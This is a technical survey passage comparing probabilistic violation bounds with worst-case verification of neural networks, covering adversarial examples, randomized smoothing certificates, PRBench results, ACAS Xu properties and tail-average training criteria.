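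Ford and colleagues related the distance to the nearest error to the error rate in noise. If a linear classifier errs on 1% of inputs under Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, its nearest error is at distance 0.23. For CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 features, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, about 24 times that distance. For most test images, the neural networks they examined came close to this linear prediction. They concluded that an ordinary error rate in noise already implies adversarial examples, so explaining them doesn't require a strange decision boundary.

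The prediction is only approximate. For one ImageNet photograph, the predicted distance to the nearest error of a particular kind was 0.246, but an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

One network for handwritten digits did not fit the pattern. *Adversarial training*, which trains a network on perturbed images found by an attack, had made it robust to small perturbations. But under normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.3, it classified 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network. It had apparently learned to turn grey pixels black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

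*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares many training methods on both kinds of noise, using 229 models trained on seven datasets. The table shows three versions of one network for CIFAR-10. The random-noise columns count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, while the last column counts all test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Training | Correct without noise | Random noise up to 0.03 | Random noise up to 0.12 | Under attack |
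|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

Training with random noise lowers the violation probability considerably but gives no protection against an attack. Adversarial training helps with both, but it lowers accuracy on clean images by 11 percentage points, so the benchmark paper is too generous when it describes the improvement under random noise as coming for free. Multiplying the columns gives the share of all images that the network classifies correctly both with and without noise. For noise up to 0.03, this share is 93% after ordinary training and 84% after adversarial training. For noise up to 0.12, the shares are 45% and 80%. A user who expects only slight random noise would be better off with the ordinary network.

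*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training networks to withstand most perturbations rather than all of them, using much less computation than adversarial training. In the PRBench measurements, however, a method of this kind, which concentrates on the worst fraction of random perturbations, took 61 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for adversarial training. The resulting network resisted a fairly weak attack on 42% of images and AutoAttack on none.

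Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, train networks specifically to lower the violation probability under random noise. Compared with standard adversarial training, their method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under strong noise from 77.0% to 80.6%, but lowered accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 32.5%. They attribute the drop to a weighting that reduces the influence of the most harmful examples. However, the same method without the weighting scored 32.2% under attack, so the cause is more likely the way they generate the training examples. In either case, the result shows that a network with a lower violation probability can be more vulnerable to an adversary.

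### An adversary who can submit anything

If the adversary can submit any input, a single unsafe point is enough for an attack to succeed, so p gives no protection. In the two-input network with independent uniform inputs, the violation probability is exactly zero, but the input x1 = 1.5, x2 = 1 is permitted and unsafe, and an adversary who submits it succeeds every time. Only a guarantee for every input the adversary can submit rules out such an attack.

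A small p makes unsafe inputs hard to find by random search, but attackers rarely have to search at random. An attack can follow the network's gradient step by step, because the gradient shows which small change to each feature would reduce the safety margin fastest. The ordinary network in the table above withstood small random noise 97.6% of the time, but the attack succeeded on every image.

Baluta and colleagues defend measuring the *density* of errors, meaning the fraction of nearby inputs on which the network errs, even though they acknowledge that an adversary "would exploit the weakest link", which may make the distance to the nearest error seem to be all that matters. Verifiers often cannot compute that distance for large networks, and attacks only find upper limits on it, which later attacks can lower, whereas measuring density requires only samples. They also found that the largest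 perturbation size at which the density stays below a small threshold correlates strongly with the perturbation size that well-known attacks need. Density is therefore useful for ranking networks, but it cannot certify one, because a tiny unsafe region right next to an image hardly changes it.

Their second reason is a defence in which the density of errors determines the outcome.

### Noise that the defender adds

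*Randomized smoothing* replaces a classifier f with an averaged classifier g. For each input x, the defender adds normal noise to many copies of x, runs f on all of them, and returns the most common answer. The adversary chooses x before the defender adds the noise.

This is the situation in the displacement bound. Suppose that f gives the answer "panda" for a noisy copy of x with probability at least q, where q is more than one half. All other answers together have a probability of at most 1 − q. If the adversary moves x by a distance s, that probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − q) + s/σ). This is below one half, and "panda" remains the most common answer, as long as

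s < σΦ⁻¹(q).

Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius is possible if q is all that anyone knows about f.

For example, suppose σ is 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies are classified as "panda". With 99.9% confidence, q is at least 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.57. No change to the image of length less than 0.57 can alter the answer of g. A change of about that length could alter one pixel by 146 of its 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by four or five levels each.

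The defender's own software generates the noise, so the certificate is sound where a similar claim about natural noise would be doubtful. Nobody has to show that a sensor's errors are normally distributed in the tails, and the adversary cannot replace the distribution. The certificate still depends on assumptions about the random number generator and the arithmetic.

However, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not the original classifier f. The original may err on an input very close to x, but g is still safe if such inputs are rare enough. Baluta and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers. The one whose nearest error is further from x errs on most of the surrounding inputs, so its smoothed version gives the wrong answer. The other errs closer to x but on few inputs overall, and its smoothed version is right.

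Sampling also limits the radius. Even if the network gives the same answer for all 100,000 copies, the data support only q ≥ 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Ten times as many samples would extend it to about 4.35σ. Adding more noise also increases the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. Each certificate took 110 seconds.

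Everyday predictions use far fewer samples, and each has an error probability that the user sets. If it is 0.1%, an adversary who can only repeat the defence's random draws could submit the same borderline image 1,000 times and have up to a 63% chance of receiving at least one answer that differs from g's true answer.

### Whether real inputs are adversarial

Mangal and colleagues object to worst-case guarantees on the premise that real inputs come from non-adversarial distributions. They limit this argument to non-malicious settings and accept that worst-case guarantees may make sense under some threat models.

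An experiment in *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) gives this position some support. On a controlled image task, Kindermans and Staats found adversarial errors almost everywhere, many of them obvious mistakes. When they allowed only perturbed images that the task itself could produce, 90% of these errors disappeared, and the rest were mostly hard cases near the true boundary between classes. Most adversarial errors may therefore never occur if nothing pushes inputs away from the natural ones, but a person who can edit an image file can create inputs that the task would never produce.

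The opposing view is that deployed systems face people who search for inputs that make them fail. Ford and colleagues add that a network that still makes errors under random noise is already insecure. Reducing the violation probability is then necessary for security, but not sufficient.

The two sides are largely discussing different systems. Mangal and colleagues are right when nobody who gains from a failure can influence the system's inputs, as with noise in a sealed sensor, and p is small enough for the number of inputs the system will process. The opposing view is right when someone has a reason to cause failures, can alter the inputs, and can easily try out changes.

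Hostile inputs can cause most failures even when they are rare. Suppose p is one in a million for ordinary inputs, and one input in 100,000 comes from an attacker who always succeeds. The overall failure rate is then about 11 in a million, and attacks cause ten of those eleven failures. Once the share of successful attacks exceeds p, reducing p further does little to lower the overall failure rate.

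People may also choose inputs to get a particular output without malicious intent. If a lender's network approves everyone who works at least 40 hours a week, applicants who learn of the rule have a reason to report 40 hours. The distribution of reported hours then depends on the network, and past records no longer describe it.

Many systems have some features that an outsider can set and others that come from nature. A verifier can then assume the worst for the first group and use a probability distribution for the second. In the two-input example with the clipping instrument, the result depends strongly on which input the adversary controls:

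| What the adversary sets | Highest violation probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.57% |
| x1 | 2.3% |
| The instrument reading x2 | 25% |
| Both inputs | 100% |

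## How probabilistic bounds relate to worst-case bounds

The two-input network has a violation probability of zero under uniform inputs, even though it can be attacked. A worst-case verifier would have flagged the attack. A worst-case proof always implies a probabilistic bound, but deriving a worst-case guarantee from a probabilistic bound requires strong extra assumptions.

### From a verified set to a probability

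Let S be a set of inputs that a worst-case verifier has proved safe. The unsafe region U then lies entirely outside S, so for every input distribution

P(X ∈ U) ≤ 1 − P(X ∈ S).

The features may depend on one another in any way and have arbitrarily heavy tails. The user needs only the probability of S and can estimate it from fresh recordings with the 3/N rule described earlier.

In the two-input network, every input with x2 below 1 is safe. The table shows the inequality applied to three choices of S. The last column uses the clipping instrument with a normal signal.

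| S contains all inputs with | Bound if x2 is uniform | Bound if x2 is clipped |
|---|---|---|
| x2 ≤ 0.9 | 5% | 3.6% |
| x2 ≤ 0.99 | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| x2 < 1 | 0 | 2.3% |

These bounds hold for any distribution of x1 and any dependence between the inputs. The 2.3% matches the figure in the section on independence for the worst possible dependence.

Verifiers that split the input space into boxes use the same inequality, with S as the union of the boxes they prove safe. Such a probabilistic verifier is therefore a worst-case verifier that may leave some inputs unproved, as long as their total probability is small.

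### When only the range of the inputs is known

Suppose the user knows only that inputs stay in some set S. The ambiguity set then contains every distribution on S. If S contains an unsafe input, one of these distributions produces that input every time, so the upper probability of a violation is 1. Otherwise, the upper probability is 0. Computing it is therefore the same problem as worst-case verification.

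Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, measure robustness to image perturbations as the lowest probability of a correct answer under any noise distribution in a chosen set. They prove that this probability lies between accuracy under attack and accuracy under one fixed noise distribution from the set. It equals accuracy under attack once the set includes distributions that always produce the same perturbation. In practice, they search among mixtures of normal distributions. This search cannot rule out worse noise, so the result may overstate the network's robustness.

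For the two-input network, a worst-case verifier rejects the permitted box and returns an unsafe input on its edge as a counterexample. This verdict is correct, and so is the violation probability of zero under uniform inputs. But the violation probability is zero only if the edge x2 = 1 has probability zero, which is true of few digital devices. An 8-bit instrument with 256 equally likely readings from −1 to 1 reads exactly 1 with probability 1/256. If x1 is uniform and independent of x2, the violation probability is then about 0.1%, which a user would miss by dismissing the counterexample as infinitely unlikely.

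Worst-case and probabilistic verification agree on ACAS Xu Properties 3 and 4, which cover encounters with another aircraft directly ahead. Under these properties, an output is unsafe if "clear of conflict" has the lowest of the five scores, which makes it the network's advice. Worst-case verifiers have proved that this never happens within the permitted input ranges on 42 of the 45 networks, so both properties hold on those networks with probability 1 under any distribution on the ranges. On network 1-7, the output is unsafe throughout the ranges for Property 3, so the violation probability is 1 under every distribution on them. The distribution does matter for Property 2, because only part of the range is unsafe on many networks.

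Limiting the density ratio, as in the section on distribution shift, gives intermediate results. Let v be the fraction of S's volume that is unsafe, and M the largest permitted ratio to the uniform density. The upper probability is then

min(1, M·v).

With M = 1, only the uniform distribution remains and the result is v. As M grows, the result rises to 1 if v is positive. In the two-input network v is zero, so the result stays at zero for every M. It reaches 1 only when the user also allows distributions that concentrate probability on an edge or a point.

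### From a small probability to every input

A small violation probability shows that unsafe inputs are rare, but some may still exist. To rule them out, the user has to know that any unsafe region would have at least a certain size, and that D gives every region of that size at least a certain probability.

A *Lipschitz constant* K, which limits how fast the safety margin g changes, can give the minimum size. If no feature changes by more than r, g changes by at most Kr. Suppose the n features range over a unit cube, with a density of at least c everywhere.

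1. Suppose that some input x* violates the property by at least m, so g(x*) ≤ −m.
2. If every feature of another input is within m/K of its value in x*, then g is at most 0 there, so that input is unsafe too.
3. Even if x* is in a corner of the unit cube, these unsafe inputs fill a smaller cube with side m/K, provided that m/K is at most 1.
4. The violation probability is therefore at least c·(m/K)ⁿ.

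A sound bound below this value proves that g is greater than −m for every input, but not that g is positive, because the region where g is slightly negative may be tiny.

This works well for the two-input network. Its output y1 changes by at most twice the largest change in an input, so K is 2. If y1 were −2.01 or lower anywhere in the permitted box, then y1 ≤ −2 would hold on a square with side 0.005. The box has an area of 8, so this square has a probability of 0.0000031 under uniform inputs. Goubault and Putot's upper bound for the probability that y1 ≤ −2 is smaller, at 0.000003, so y1 must stay above −2.01 throughout the box. This is only 0.01 looser than the exact worst-case result, which is that y1 never falls below −2.

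The argument breaks down as the number of features grows. The table assumes uniform inputs in a unit cube and an unsafe region with side length 0.05.

| Features | Probability of the region | Random inputs without a failure needed to rule it out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 1,200 |
| 5 | 3 in 10 million | 10 million |
| 784 | 10⁻¹⁰²⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰²⁰ |

With five features, the test takes ten million runs of the network, which is easy for a network as small as ACAS Xu's, but with 784 features, sampling would take far too many runs. To lower its bound to 10⁻¹⁰²⁰, a verifier would have to prove practically the whole cube safe, so it would make just as much sense to attempt a worst-case proof.

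A non-uniform distribution makes this worse, because the region may lie where the density is lowest. If five independent normal features have ranges that end three standard deviations from the mean, a corner region with side 0.05 has a probability of about 4 in 100 trillion, roughly seven million times less than under uniform inputs. For large networks, the provable values of K are also often far too high, which shrinks the guaranteed region further.

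### Choosing the set

Worst-case bounds require much weaker assumptions about the inputs than probabilistic bounds do, but they apply only to inputs in S, a set that someone has to choose.

This choice is difficult for images. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues examined a network from Audi that computes a car's next waypoint and orientation from camera images. When they let every pixel take any value, verification always produced counterexamples that experts rejected, such as images without any texture. They therefore recorded the values of neurons near the output for all the training images, and defined S by limiting each neuron to the range between its lowest and highest recorded values. These ranges alone were often too loose, so in some cases they also limited the differences between the values of neighbouring neurons.

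With sets of this kind, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network's suggested steering is never far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it is never straight ahead in a right-hand bend, and they suspect the cause is the network itself.

The proof depends on two conditions. Because the images came from one segment of a German motorway, a monitor must warn whenever a neuron's value leaves S. A second network must also recognise which images show a right-hand bend, and the proof does not cover bends that it misses. If γ is the probability of such a miss, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. The worst-case proof about images therefore depends on a probability, γ, which varies with where the car drives.

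Suppose an engineer builds such a set, S, from the ranges of 100 neurons recorded on 10,000 independent images not used in training. For each neuron, the probability that a new image gives a value outside the recorded range is at most 2/10,001, so at most about 2% of new images will fall outside S. Also limiting the 99 differences between neighbouring neurons to their recorded ranges raises this bound to about 4%. The smaller S makes the proof easier but covers fewer inputs. Both figures could be considerably higher if the engineer used training images, because the network has already adapted to them and neighbouring video frames are far from independent.

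A major practical advantage of worst-case assumptions is that a monitor can often check whether an input is in S before the system acts on the output, whereas it cannot tell from a single input whether that input came from D. But the check is impossible for a certificate that covers all images within ε of an original image x0, because the system receives only the perturbed image. A stuck pixel or a sticker on a road sign can change a few pixels by far more than ε, and then the certificate no longer applies.

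Even when S is the same, a probabilistic guarantee can look like a worst-case one. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that label every pixel of an image and are too large for existing worst-case tools. It defines a pixel as robust if no permitted perturbation changes its label. But its method draws perturbations from a distribution on the permitted set, and guarantees the label only with a chosen probability under that distribution. Perturbations drawn from another distribution on the same set could change the label every time.

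### Counting unsafe inputs

A yes-or-no verdict is the same for a network with one tiny unsafe region and a network that fails on half of its inputs. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) therefore defines the *violation rate*, the number of unsafe inputs divided by the number of permitted inputs. For real-valued features both numbers are infinite, so in practice the violation rate is the violation probability under a uniform distribution.

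Counting the possible inputs would give a different violation rate from measuring their volume. If a computer stores a feature between 0 and 1 as a 32-bit floating-point number, only about 0.8% of the possible values are above 0.5, because floating-point numbers are much denser near zero. A network that fails whenever the feature exceeds 0.5 would therefore have a violation rate of 50% by volume but about 0.8% by counting.

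In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues also record where the safe inputs are. Locating all the safe inputs exactly is intractable for large problems, so their method samples 3,500 inputs in a box. If all are safe, it classifies the box as safe, and if all are unsafe, as unsafe. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats, down to a minimum size. With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.5% of the volume of every box classified as safe is actually safe.

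For one small network with two inputs, the method found 78.5% of the volume safe in 0.4 seconds, while an exact count took 234 minutes and gave 79.1%. For Property 2 on ACAS Xu network 2-1, the method found 97.5% safe, compared with 99.25% in a million random samples. Up to 0.5% of each box counted as safe may be unsafe, so the total unsafe fraction is at most 3.0%. This bound doesn't carry over to other distributions, because a distribution could concentrate on that 0.5%.

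On network 3-3, every sample was safe, so the method classified the entire range as safe. This result alone still allows 0.5% of the range to be unsafe. Marzari and colleagues then ran a worst-case verifier, which confirmed that there are no violations. Only this second result shows that the violation probability is zero under every distribution on the range.

### Criteria between the average and the worst case

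*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) uses a user-chosen tolerance ρ to define the previous section's training goal of withstanding most perturbations. An image counts as a failure only if more than a fraction ρ of the random perturbations cause an error. Even with ρ = 0, this criterion ignores errors that have probability zero, so it would accept the two-input network under uniform inputs.

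Because the tolerance criterion is hard to optimise, Robey and colleagues train with a tail average, the conditional value-at-risk from the section on sets of distributions. For a single assumed distribution and level ρ, this average equals the largest mean loss under any distribution whose density is at most 1/ρ times the assumed density, which is the same kind of limit as M above. Training on the worst 1% therefore protects against noise whose density is up to 100 times what the user assumed.

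Other researchers have used the L^q norm, (E[loss^q])^(1/q), or a soft maximum, (1/t)·ln E[exp(t·loss)]. In the next table, the loss is 1 for an unsafe input and 0 for a safe one.

| Criterion | Violation probability of one in a million | Violation probability of zero, but an unsafe input exists |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.000001 | 0 |
| Tail average, worst 1% | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Soft maximum, t = 10 | 0.002 | 0 |
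| L^q norm, q = 10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tolerance ρ = 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Tolerance ρ = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1 |

Only the worst-case criterion detects the unsafe input in the last column. The middle column also supports Robey and colleagues' objection that the values of q and t have no clear meaning for a user. The tolerance ρ is much easier to interpret.

Lowering the tolerance ρ brings the requirement closer to the worst case, but very slowly when there are many features. For two classes of normally distributed inputs, Robey and colleagues derive the best linear classifier for perturbations of length up to ε. This classifier must allow for a displacement that random perturbations exceed with probability ρ. With 784 features, the displacement is 0.08ε at a tolerance of 1% and 0.17ε at one in a million. Reaching 0.5ε would take a tolerance below 10⁻⁵⁰, and the worst case requires the full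 ε. The small displacement explains their result that the loss of accuracy vanishes in high dimensions for any positive ρ, but not in the worst case. It also explains why the result offers so little protection against an attacker.

They also show that, for some problems, learning with a positive tolerance takes no more data than ordinary learning. But Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, prove that under one natural relaxation, a learner that must choose from a fixed class of classifiers can fail even if the class is simple by the standard measure, its VC dimension.

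The practical benefit of training on tail averages is uncertain. Robey and colleagues found a clear improvement on CIFAR-10, but Zhang and colleagues did not reproduce it in PRBench. The table gives the share of test images that withstand at least 99% of random perturbations of nearly the same size. The PRBench values are again the published figures multiplied by the accuracy on clean images.

| Training | Robey and colleagues | PRBench |
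|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79% | 85% |
| With random noise | 79% | 89% |
| Tail average | 89% | 83% |
| Adversarial | 82% | 82% |

In PRBench, training with random noise did best, and training on the tail average did worse than ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is an inconsistency in how the original code treats images that are misclassified without noise, but the adjustment for clean accuracy should remove most of its effect. Other details of the training probably matter more. Training on tail averages also gave little protection against attacks in Robey and colleagues' experiments. The network that withstood 99% of perturbations on 89% of images classified only 0.7% of images correctly under attack, compared with 47% after adversarial training.

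The 2026 method *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* starts from a lower bound on the probability of a correct answer under noise. Zhang and colleagues write this bound with a Kullback-Leibler divergence, but most of its terms cancel and leave Markov's inequality. A misclassified input has a cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, of at least ln 2, so

violation probability ≤ mean loss / ln 2.

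Maximising the bound means minimising the mean loss under random noise, which is an average-case criterion. The practical algorithm estimates this mean from a few adversarially chosen samples, weighted to correct for how they were chosen. With so few samples the correction is incomplete, which probably makes the method somewhat more like adversarial training.

### Which guarantee survives which change

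The last table compares three guarantees when the inputs differ from what the user assumed. A guarantee survives if its original statement remains true without further analysis. The entries describe the general case, where D assigns some probability to inputs that the verifier has not proved safe.

| Change | Bound for one distribution D | Bound for an ambiguity set | Worst-case bound on S |
|---|---|---|---|
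| The features are correlated | Only if D includes the correlation | If the set allows that dependence | Yes, for inputs in S |
| The tails are heavier than assumed | No | If the set allows such tails | Yes, but more inputs may fall outside S |
| The inputs shift within S | No, but saved boxes allow a quick update | If the set contains the new distribution | Yes |
| The inputs shift outside S | No | If the set contains the new distribution | No |
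| An adversary chooses the inputs | No | Only if the set contains every distribution the adversary can produce | Yes, unless the adversary can leave S |
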